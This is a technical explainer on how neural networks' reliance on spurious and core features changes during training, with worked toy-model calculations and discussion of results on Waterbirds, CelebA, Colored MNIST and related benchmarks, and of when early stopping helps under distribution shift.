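# How reliance on spurious and core features changes during training, and when stopping early helps under distribution shift

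## Background: two kinds of feature and how reliance on them is measured

A neural network learns to classify by adjusting its weights in many small steps to reduce its error on labelled training examples. There is usually more than one way to do this. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label both in the training data and in data of a different kind. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but predicts it differently, or not at all, once the data change. A network may use either or both, and how much it relies on each can change during training. Researchers disagree about the direction of this change. The disagreement matters in practice for deciding when to stop training, and early stopping, the usual method for deciding this, was developed for a different problem.

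### Birds, faces and coloured digits

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that much later work on shortcuts uses. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted each bird onto a new background, and called the result Waterbirds. The label records whether the bird is a waterbird (a gull, say, or a pelican) or a landbird. The bird itself is therefore the core feature and the background the spurious one. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. Crossing the label with the background gives four groups. *ExMap* (2024) and *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) both list their sizes in the training set of 4,795 images:

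| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 4,555 images in which background and bird match are the majority examples, and the 240 in which they don't are the minority examples. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training set correctly. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so the same classifier would be right half the time.

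Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples without treating any group specially. The 56 waterbirds on land have a combined weight of little more than 1% in that average.

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution on which the model has to perform. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the kind discussed here. The input splits into two parts, x = (x_c, x_s). The distribution of x_c given the label is the same in training and test, while the distribution of x_s given the label changes. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh examples from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from another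 specified distribution. Because models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy, some studies instead report effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level predicted from its ID accuracy using the trend across other models.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. It can be used without knowing how the groups will be mixed after the shift, because no mix can push overall accuracy below it. It can be far lower than average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds until it fitted every training image. Its average test accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

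Two other datasets, CelebA and Colored MNIST, come up repeatedly. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, where the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the task is to predict whether a handwritten digit is below five, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Each digit is then coloured red or green so that the colour matches the resulting label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set.

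These datasets differ in whether the core or the spurious feature better predicts the label in training. In Colored MNIST, the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time and colour predicts it more often, so minimising training error favours using colour. In Waterbirds, the bird is the better predictor, so a network that uses the background is relying on the less reliable feature. Barsbey and colleagues restrict their study to tasks of this second kind, in which the core feature is perfectly informative in training and the spurious one is not. A finding about training length on one kind of task may well not hold on the other. Later authors also reuse the name Colored MNIST for recipes with other proportions, so a dataset's name does not always identify which kind it is.

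### Predictivity, availability and the bias towards simple features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two quantities that earlier work had treated as one. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated artificial data from two hidden variables, a core feature and a shortcut, each with its own predictivity. They multiplied each variable by an amplification factor, which served as the measure of availability, and embedded both in a 100-dimensional input. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Images gave a similar result.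 A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network above, learned to classify images containing a circle and a square, each with its own informative colour, and it relied too heavily on the shape that covered more pixels. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, are such effective shortcuts.

Deciding whether a network relies too heavily on a shortcut requires a standard of comparison. If two features each carry some information about the label that the other lacks, the best possible classifier for the training distribution uses both, including the shortcut. Using the shortcut becomes a mistake only after the distribution shifts. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the trained network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

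A feature's availability depends on the computation needed to extract it as well as on its size. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave a five-layer network an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a difficult one, which combines inputs by exclusive-or and so needs at least one more layer. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label 80% of the time and the difficult one agreed 90% of the time. This tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are easy to compute, even when harder ones predict as well or better, is called simplicity bias. Measurements on real images are consistent with it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that shortcuts in these images had lower predictivity and higher availability than core features.

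### What early stopping was designed to detect

Classical early stopping is a defence against overfitting. The practitioner sets aside part of the training data as a validation set, trains on the rest, and measures the validation error every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Training ends when that error starts to rise, and the practitioner keeps the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) from before the rise. In practice the validation error fluctuates, and there are many ad hoc rules for telling a temporary rise from a lasting one.

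The theory behind early stopping compares two runs of gradient descent. One uses the finite sample, and the other, which is hypothetical, uses the entire distribution from which the sample came. The error of the real run comes from its distance from the hypothetical run and from the hypothetical run's remaining distance from the best predictor. More steps reduce the second distance but can increase the first, as the model begins to fit accidents of the particular sample, so a good stopping time balances the two.

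The classical argument for early stopping considers only one distribution. Both runs are meant to find the best predictor for the training distribution, and the validation set is a random sample of the training data, so it contains the same spurious correlation at about the same strength. If 95% of waterbirds in the training set are over water, about 95% of those in the validation set are too, and a model that relies on the background scores well on both. Validation error can therefore fall steadily whether accuracy on the minority examples rises, falls or stays the same. The checkpoint with the lowest validation error may also perform best under the shift, but the classical argument gives no reason to expect this.

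Published results can obscure this. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in both the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, and they warn that in practice a validation set would more typically be as skewed as the training data. Selecting a checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set therefore already uses information about the shift.

### Decoding a feature and depending on it

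Saying that a network "has learned" the bird, or the background, by a given checkpoint can mean two things, which researchers measure differently.

A feature is decodable at a layer if it can be predicted from the network's activations there. The standard test is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the checkpoint, records the layer's activations on a set of images, and trains a single linear layer to predict the feature from them. High accuracy on held-out images shows that the feature is decodable at that layer. Reliance is how much the network's output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays the same. To test for it, the experimenter edits the input, by replacing a water background with a land one or by removing the background, and measures how the output changes.

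In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used an edit of this kind to measure reliance. They trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of small stacked images, with the core feature at the bottom and a perfectly correlated spurious feature on top, then blanked out the top half of the test images. When the bottom showed a coat or a dress and the top a handwritten 0 or 1, accuracy was 99.95% on ordinary validation images and 50.75%, which is chance, with the digit blanked. When the top instead showed a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than a coat, the two figures were 99.12% and 98.95%. The two networks had similar validation accuracy, even though the first did not depend on the core feature at all and the second depended on it almost completely.

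For squared error, reliance and harm are connected by an identity, which *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives. Let h be the model's output, and let h̄ be the same output averaged over the spurious feature with the core feature held fixed. Then, after the shift,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes, and it adds directly to the error. The identity holds exactly only if, after the shift, the spurious feature gives no information about the label beyond what the core feature gives. If the correlation reverses instead of vanishing, as in Colored MNIST, relying on the spurious feature can increase the error even more.

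A probe can overstate a feature's role, because activations may hold information that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, gives the example of leftovers from earlier processing. Probes can recover some features even from untrained networks with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the technique, observes that early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe recovers. A probe can also understate a feature's role, because a linear layer may fail to recover a feature that the activations encode nonlinearly. Finally, if birds and backgrounds are correlated in the images used to train a probe for the bird, the probe may be detecting the background.

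Both errors appear in the experiments of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image networks that count objects. It compares probing with patching, in which the experimenter overwrites some of a network's activations and checks whether the answer changes. In the final layer, a probe could accurately recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but overwriting those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, overwriting the activations at those positions flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

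Tests of reliance have their own weaknesses. An image with a blank half resembles nothing in the training data, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect how unusual the image is. Swapping in another plausible background avoids this, but only works if someone has identified the feature and can edit it cleanly. More important for questions about training, a reliance test does not show what the network could easily learn to do next. A network whose output ignores the bird has zero reliance on it at that checkpoint, whether it has no representation of the bird or a serviceable one that a little further training could connect to the output.

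Most studies that follow networks through training report worst-group or OOD accuracy instead of either quantity. This accuracy depends on reliance, but also on many other things. A model can fail on waterbirds over land because it uses the background, or because 56 training pictures are too few to learn what such birds look like. A rise in worst-group accuracy late in training is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model has come to rely more on the core feature.

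### A model with two features

A toy model, constructed here from standard ingredients rather than taken from the literature, makes the question precise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs are a spurious feature x_s and a core feature x_c. Feature i equals a_i·y with probability p_i and −a_i·y otherwise. Given y, the two features are independent. The amplitude a_i represents availability, much as amplification does in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, and p_i is predictivity. The quantity m_i = 2p_i − 1 is 0 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one.

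The model's output is f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c, and its prediction is the sign of f. The loss is half the expected squared error, ½E(y − f)². Training is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, and both weights start at zero. Differentiating the loss gives

dw/dt = b − Hw, where b_i = E[x_i y] and H_ij = E[x_i x_j].

For these features, b_i = a_i m_i. The diagonal entries of H are a_s² and a_c², and the off-diagonal entry is a_s a_c m_s m_c. So b measures how strongly each feature is associated with the label, and H measures how large the features are and how strongly they are associated with each other.

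To solve the equation, take the eigenvectors of H, the directions v_k in which H acts as multiplication by a number λ_k. Along each of them the weights evolve on their own:

v_k·w(t) = (v_k·b / λ_k) · (1 − e^(−λ_k t)).

The weight along each direction approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate equal to that direction's eigenvalue, so the model learns directions with large eigenvalues first. If the spurious feature has a much larger amplitude than the core feature, the fast direction is almost exactly along the spurious feature, with an eigenvalue near a_s², and the slow direction is almost along the core feature, with an eigenvalue near a_c²(1 − m_s² m_c²). If the amplitudes are equal, the fast direction is the sum of the two features and the slow direction is their difference. In that case, the model quickly learns the combined weight on the two features, and more slowly learns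 the difference between their weights, which determines its prediction when the features disagree.

The same law governs some real networks in an idealised limit. As a network grows very wide, its training under squared loss comes to depend on a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Lim and colleagues use the standard result that the error along each eigenvector of this kernel decays as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. They prove for linear networks that features shared by larger clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues. A shortcut that holds for most of the data would be expected to be among these features. In small convolutional networks trained on Waterbirds, the components with large eigenvalues responded mostly to the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with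 Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition of the same form as the comparison between b_s and b_c, again for wide networks. Early in training, the spurious feature is learned faster if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and 2α − 1 corresponds to m_s.

In the toy model, reliance has a simple expression. Reversing the sign of feature i changes the output by 2a_i w_i, so r_i = a_i w_i measures reliance on it. Near the start of training r_i ≈ a_i² m_i t, and the amplitude counts twice over, once because a large feature makes its weight grow faster and once because the weight then multiplies a larger input. At the end of training, unless both features are perfect,

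r_s = m_s(1 − m_c²) / (1 − m_s² m_c²) and r_c = m_c(1 − m_s²) / (1 − m_s² m_c²).

The final solution does not depend on the amplitudes, so in this model availability affects only the course of training. Predictivity alone determines the final solution, in which the more predictive feature has the greater influence.

That is also the model's main limitation. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively free of shortcut bias, but that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A deep network may therefore rely on an available feature in a way this model cannot reproduce.

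At test time the spurious feature reverses, so p_s becomes 1 − p_s and nothing else changes. The prediction follows whichever feature has the larger r. If that is the core feature, accuracy is p_c both before and after the shift, and if it is the spurious feature, accuracy is p_s in distribution and 1 − p_s out of distribution (OOD). OOD accuracy therefore jumps only when one feature overtakes the other, even though reliance changes throughout training. Real accuracy curves are smoother because real examples vary in how clearly they show each feature, but they can also stay level while reliance changes.

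The model deliberately leaves out finite-sample effects. The expectations in b and H cover the whole training distribution, so there is no sampling noise to fit, and the ID loss never rises under gradient flow. Classical early stopping would therefore never stop training. If OOD accuracy peaks and then declines in such a model, the change of distribution is the only cause. However, the model cannot memorise individual minority examples, as large networks can. The remaining question is whether reliance moves towards the core feature, away from it, or neither as the weights go from w = 0 to their final values, and which of these happens during training in networks with millions of weights.

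## The view that core features catch up if training continues

A network first strengthens whichever feature reduces its loss fastest, often a shortcut. It soon fits the majority examples using the shortcut, so most of the remaining loss comes from minority examples, where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Further training should therefore shift reliance to the core feature, because using it reduces this remaining loss. If this is right, early stopping is harmful under distribution shift because it keeps a checkpoint from when the network relies most on the shortcut. ID accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem, since the shortcut has already made it high.

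### A small but perfect core feature

The two-feature model shows the whole sequence. Let the spurious feature have amplitude a_s = 1 and agree with the label 90% of the time. Let the core feature have amplitude a_c = 0.1 and always agree with it. The core feature is then the better predictor but ten times smaller. This gives m_s = 0.8 and m_c = 1, and so

b = (0.8, 0.1), H_ss = 1, H_cc = 0.01, H_sc = 0.08.

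The eigenvalues of H sum to its trace, 1.01, and multiply to its determinant, 0.01 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, so they are the roots of λ² − 1.01λ + 0.0036 = 0, which are 1.006 and 0.00358. The time constant along each eigenvector is 1/λ, which is about 1 unit for the fast direction and about 280 for the slow one.

Training ends where Hw = b, at w_s = 0 and w_c = 10. Substituting the eigenvectors into the solution for w(t) and multiplying each weight by its amplitude gives the reliance on each feature:

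r_s(t) = 0.798 (e^(−0.00358t) − e^(−1.006t))

r_c(t) = 1 − 0.994 e^(−0.00358t) − 0.006 e^(−1.006t).

After the first few units of time, the terms in e^(−1.006t) are negligible. The model then relies equally on the two features when 1 = (0.798 + 0.994) e^(−0.00358t), which gives t = ln(1.792)/0.00358, or about 163.

On 90% of the training examples, both features indicate the correct label, and the model classifies these correctly from the first step. It classifies the other 10% correctly only if r_c exceeds r_s. Training accuracy therefore stays at 90% until t = 163 and then jumps to 100%. If the spurious correlation reverses at test time, both features indicate the correct label on only 10% of examples, so test accuracy jumps from 10% to 100% at t = 163.

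| t | r_s | r_c | Training loss | Training accuracy | Accuracy under reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.171 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.087 | 90% | 10% |
| 163 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.055 | jumps to 100% | jumps to 100% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.021 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

Reliance on the shortcut peaks at t = 5.6, and the core feature takes 29 times as long to overtake it. During that time, accuracy does not change on the training data or on an ID validation set. A rule that ends training when validation accuracy has not improved for a while would therefore probably keep a checkpoint with 10% accuracy under reversal. A rule based on validation loss would do better, because the loss falls by about two-thirds while accuracy is flat.

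Even a linear model can thus change its preference partway through training. *Bias in Motion* (2024), a theoretical study of training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples), describes a related effect in which a linear classifier's preference between groups of examples can change during training.

### Earlier work on the order of learning

The idea that networks learn simple things first predates most work on shortcuts. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) recount an experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) in which a network's early predictions closely matched those of the best linear predictor for the task. The network used more complex features only later, to improve further. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) described a preference for low frequencies, now called spectral bias, in which networks fit slowly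 varying functions of the input before rapidly varying ones. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) found that networks first use differences between the class averages, then the covariances of the inputs, and finally higher-order statistics.

These three results describe different things. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, cautions that spectral bias concerns the frequencies of the function the network learns, while the results on class averages and covariances concern the statistics of the data. Neither straightforwardly generalises the other. The two-feature model fits neither description well, since both of its features enter linearly and the model learns the larger one first because of its size.

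The historical results also don't show whether a network that starts with a linear predictor keeps using the simple features after it adds more complex ones. Testing whether the core feature catches up requires tracking the network's reliance on each feature separately, which is easiest on artificial data.

### How much a shortcut delays the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built such data from strings of +1s and −1s. One block of positions determines the core feature, a second determines the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. The label always equals the core feature, and the spurious feature matches the label with a probability that corresponds to p_s in the two-feature model. Because each feature is a known function of known positions, the experimenters can set its complexity exactly.

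They used two kinds of function, parities and staircases. A parity multiplies all the values in its block, so no smaller set of positions helps predict the answer. A staircase function takes the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to the full product, so the short products partly predict the answer and help the network learn the longer ones. As the number of positions grows, parities become exponentially harder to learn, while staircase functions become only polynomially harder.

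Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units by SGD, using fresh examples throughout. They tested it on data in which the two features were independent and recorded its core correlation, which is 1 when every prediction matches the core feature and 0 when half of them do. They then counted the epochs until this correlation reached 0.95.

The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially. Training time changed little with the strength of the correlation until p_s reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Even at 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly. This is probably the clearest evidence that core features catch up, because the spurious feature was much easier to learn and almost always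 gave the right answer.

The paper's analysis explains both why the shortcut leads early and the delay that follows. At the start of training, the gradient on the positions of a parity shrinks rapidly as the parity gets longer. For a spurious parity of s positions and a core parity of c positions in an input of length n, the ratio of the spurious gradient to the core gradient is roughly (2p_s − 1) n^((c−s)/2), up to a constant. With s = 4 and c = 10, this grows as n³. The network therefore learns the spurious parity first, unless p_s is so close to one half that the factor 2p_s − 1 cancels this advantage.

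The delay comes from what the shortcut leaves for the core feature to explain. The experiments used cross-entropy loss, under which each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose the network has learned to make the best possible use of the spurious feature and nothing else. It then gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − p_s on each majority example and p_s on each minority example. Majority examples make up a share p_s of the data and minority examples a share 1 − p_s, so the total pull of each group is p_s(1 − p_s). On the weights for the spurious feature the two pulls oppose each other and cancel. On the weights for the core feature they add up to 2p_s(1 − p_s). If the spurious feature were unrelated to the label, the pull on the core weights would be ½. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient for the core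 feature by

4p_s(1 − p_s).

The same factor appears in the two-feature model, although that model uses a different loss. With a perfect core feature, the slow eigenvalue is close to a_c²(1 − m_s²), and 1 − m_s² = 1 − (2p_s − 1)² = 4p_s(1 − p_s). For p_s = 0.9 the factor is 0.36, which is why the core feature's time constant in the worked case is about 280 with the shortcut and 100 alone.

If the delay is the inverse of this factor, core learning takes 1.6 times as long at p_s = 0.8, 2.8 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99. A smooth formula can therefore look much like a threshold near 0.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other causes of the apparent threshold. The spurious feature has the larger initial gradient only above a certain correlation, and a high correlation makes it harder for gradient descent to unlearn the spurious feature. The formula describes only the moment when the network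 has learned the spurious feature and none of the core feature. Their calculations show that the slowdown eases as the core feature grows.

Networks sometimes learn the spurious and core features at the same time. With parities of 4 and 10 positions, the network matched the spurious feature almost completely before it began to learn the core one, but with staircase functions of 7 and 14 positions it learned both at once, starting with the shorter products of each. The stage of greatest reliance on the shortcut is therefore most distinct when the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is true of the standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. Experiments on those datasets may well make the two stages look more separate than they usually are.

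### Whether the network forgets the shortcut

"Catching up" could mean that the core feature replaces the shortcut or that the network adds it to a shortcut that remains. The shortcut disappears in the two-feature model when the core feature is perfect, but it usually remained in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Different hidden units learned the two features in those experiments, and almost all the units that specialised in the spurious feature early in training still did at the end.

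Qiu and colleagues also measured how much information the network held about each feature. They retrained the last layer on balanced data as a linear probe for each feature and called the resulting correlation the decoded correlation. When p_s was high, the decoded spurious correlation stayed high through extended training. When p_s was about 0.6, it declined as the network learned the core feature.

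The choice of loss helps to explain the difference from the two-feature model. Suppose the network's output is γ_s times the spurious feature plus γ_c times the core feature, with each feature equal to +1 or −1. Write φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average cross-entropy loss is, up to a constant factor,

L = −p_s log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − p_s) log φ(γ_c − γ_s).

Setting the derivative with respect to γ_s to zero gives the best γ_s for a fixed γ_c. When γ_c = 0, it is log(p_s/(1 − p_s)), which is 2.2 for p_s = 0.9. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls toward a limit of half that value, or 1.1. (Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, which does not follow from this equation.) Since γ_c can keep growing, the shortcut eventually stops changing predictions, so worst-group accuracy can be perfect while the model still relies somewhat on the shortcut.

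Retraining the last layer improved core correlation at all stages of training, especially early on. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 on core units and 0.97 on spurious units before retraining. After retraining on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01. An early checkpoint's reliance on the shortcut may therefore be easier to correct than its predictions suggest, if balanced data is available for retraining.

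Whether the shortcut fades also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so weights with small gradients can move about as fast as weights with large ones. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two on Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data. The core feature was a staircase function of 8 positions, the spurious feature was a single position, and the two features agreed 90% of the time. They trained the networks for 80,000 epochs on 10,000 fixed examples.

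The network learned the spurious feature early with both optimisers. With SGD it then gradually learned part of the core feature and retained the spurious one. With Adam it quickly lost the spurious feature as it learned the core one. At the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached, the SGD network had a decoded correlation of 0.51 for the core feature and 0.78 for the spurious one, compared with 0.87 and 0.36 for the Adam network. Training to the end improved the Adam network further, to 0.95 for the core feature and 0.20 for the spurious one, but barely changed the SGD network, which ended at 0.51 and 0.81.

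Those figures come from one way of setting the initial weights. Vasudeva and colleagues tried three others, with these results at the end of training:

| Initial weights | SGD: decoded core | SGD: decoded spurious | Adam: decoded core | Adam: decoded spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Normal, scale 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Normal, scale 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
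| Normal, scale 1 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The result for Adam is stable, but the decoded spurious correlation under SGD ranges from 0.49 to 0.95 and varies widely between random seeds in some rows. SGD retained the shortcut in most of these runs, but the results don't support a general rule. The fit to the core feature also fell well short of the perfect fit that Qiu and colleagues obtained with SGD. Their network was wider and trained on fresh examples throughout, and either difference could explain the gap.

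The two-feature model suggests why Adam helps. In its simplest form, without averaging over past gradients, Adam uses only the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed. Reliance on a feature then initially grows in proportion to its amplitude instead of its amplitude squared. In the worked case, w_s rises until its gradient reaches zero at t = 0.74, then falls along the line w_s = 0.8 − 0.08w_c while w_c continues to grow at a constant speed. The core feature overtakes the shortcut at t = 4.4. Units of time are not comparable between the two optimisers, but ratios of times are. With Adam, the core feature takes 6 times as long to overtake the shortcut as the shortcut takes to reach its peak, compared with 29 times under ordinary gradient flow.

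The advantage varies on more realistic data. Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on four benchmarks and kept the checkpoints with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Adam raised worst-group test accuracy from 54% to 67% on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and from 44% to 70% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA were under two points and within the variation between runs.

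### Longer fine-tuning and larger learning rates

An earlier result from language processing connects this view directly to the question of when to stop training. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tracked BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, as it learned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, one usually does follow from the other, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "the judge was praised by the lawyer" and "the judge praised the lawyer". Such pairs are rare in MultiNLI, the training set, and served as the minority examples.

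Average accuracy on held-out data stopped rising at around epoch 5. Accuracy on held-out minority examples kept rising until around epoch 10, and the training loss on minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Overall accuracy showed no sign of overfitting during this time. Memorisation cannot fully explain the later gains, because accuracy improved on minority examples the model had not trained on. The study concludes that ID validation accuracy is not a sufficient basis for early stopping.

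Common practice at the time was to stop even earlier. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) fine-tuned its models on the full training set for 3 epochs, using each task's default settings, and then for 3 more epochs on likely minority examples only. If the timings above are typical, a 3-epoch run ends well before the minority examples have had their full effect. But those timings come from one model and one task, and the model's pretraining may have made the few minority examples unusually useful.

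The size of each training step may matter as well as the number of steps. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates made networks more robust to spurious correlations across many datasets, architectures and optimisers. In one of their datasets, Double MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and a brighter digit on the right matches it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks responded more to the left digit when trained with high learning rates and more to the bright one when trained with low rates.

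If core features catch up as training continues, a larger learning rate may help simply by taking the network further in the same number of steps. Under gradient flow, time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. This may not be the full explanation, however. Barsbey and colleagues think minority examples that the network confidently misclassifies at large learning rates play an important role, and this mechanism could favour the core feature even between runs with the same t. Their result supports the catch-up view only to the extent that the benefit comes from getting further through training.

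### What catching up requires

The core feature catches up only if it predicts the training label better than the shortcut does, because the solution the two-feature model converges to depends only on how predictive each feature is. This condition holds in Waterbirds but not in the original Colored MNIST.

Catching up also requires minority examples in the training data, and it takes longer when they are rarer. If p_s rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the worked case, the core feature overtakes the shortcut at about t = 1,720 instead of 163. If p_s = 1, there are no minority examples and the slow eigenvalue is zero. The model then stays at r_s = 0.99 and r_c = 0.01 however long it trains.

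Real networks can do better than this when the shortcut is not much more available than the core feature. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2, adding a 2 × 2 pixel patch whose colour matched the class in every training image. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 67% with SGD. The networks had learned something about the digits without any minority examples, but this result is not evidence that they would do so with a large and obvious shortcut.

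The number of minority examples matters separately from their share. Qiu and colleagues' network learned the core function even at p_s = 0.99, because training kept supplying new minority examples. Results were worse with fixed datasets. On 60,000 examples of a hard staircase task with p_s = 0.9, core correlation ended at 0.56, compared with 0.76 when the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. Qiu and colleagues also report that a network trained on Waterbirds from random initial weights fails to learn the core feature at all.

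Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar limit with images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has only about 10,000 training images of these two classes, so the digit would disagree with the label in about 500 examples. After up to 500 epochs, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 14% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 85% and 71%, so both networks had learned a good deal of information about the vehicles that they did not use in their original predictions.

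## The view that an early shortcut blocks core features

The core feature catches up only because the shortcut leaves some training examples misclassified. A network changes in response to its errors, so if a shortcut fits almost every example, very little error remains to make the network learn the core feature. On this view, the feature the network learns first stays dominant. Early and late checkpoints both rely on the shortcut, so it matters little when training stops, and a remedy has to change the data, the loss or the optimiser.

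### How a well-fitted example loses its influence

The argument rests on the shape of the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. For an example with label y = ±1 and model output f, the margin is m = yf. (This m is unrelated to m_s and m_c in the two-feature model.) The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and large when the model is also confident. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and differentiating it shows that the example's gradient on every weight carries the factor

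1/(1 + e^m).

Training starts at m = 0, where this factor is 0.5. It falls to 0.119 at m = 2 and 0.0067 at m = 5. An example with a margin of 5 therefore contributes about one seventy-fifth as much to the gradient as it did at the start. This decline is called gradient saturation.

The factor depends only on the margin, regardless of which feature produced it. If a network confidently classifies a gull as a waterbird because of the sea behind it, training on that photograph barely changes the weights that respond to the gull. Gradient starvation is the resulting failure to learn a useful feature because another feature has already removed most of the error.

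Misclassified examples don't saturate. At m = −5 the factor is 0.993, so a minority example that the shortcut misclassifies by this margin has about 150 times the weight in the gradient of a majority example classified correctly at m = 5. Whether starvation is permanent therefore depends on how many minority examples there are.

### Two perfect features

With none, the two-feature model never moves off the shortcut, and working through this case shows why. Keep the amplitudes a_s = 1 and a_c = 0.1 from the earlier case, but let both features always agree with the label. Under squared loss,

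b = (1, 0.1), H_ss = 1, H_cc = 0.01, H_sc = 0.1.

The determinant of H is zero, so its eigenvalues are 1.01 and 0. The vector b lies exactly along the eigenvector for 1.01, which gives

w_s(t) = 0.990 (1 − e^(−1.01t)) and w_c(t) = 0.099 (1 − e^(−1.01t)).

The final weights are 0.990 and 0.099. Multiplying them by the amplitudes gives a reliance of 0.990 on the spurious feature and 0.0099 on the core feature, so the core feature supplies about 1% of the output. This share is the same throughout training because the two weights grow in a fixed proportion. If the spurious feature reverses at test time, it outweighs the core feature on every example, and accuracy is 0% at every checkpoint. If the spurious feature becomes random instead, accuracy is 50% at every checkpoint, so stopping early doesn't help in either case.

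The gradient on the core weight is a_c times the remaining error. If the core feature were the only one, the error would shrink as e^(−0.01t), and the gradient would add up over training to 0.1/0.01 = 10, the weight the feature needs to predict the label on its own. With the shortcut present, the error shrinks about a hundred times faster, as e^(−1.01t), so the gradient adds up to only 0.1/1.01 = 0.099.

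Under the logistic loss the gradient never quite reaches zero, so longer training might seem to offer more hope. In this model it doesn't. The margin grows according to dm/dt = 1.01/(1 + e^m), whose solution satisfies

m + e^m = 1 + 1.01t.

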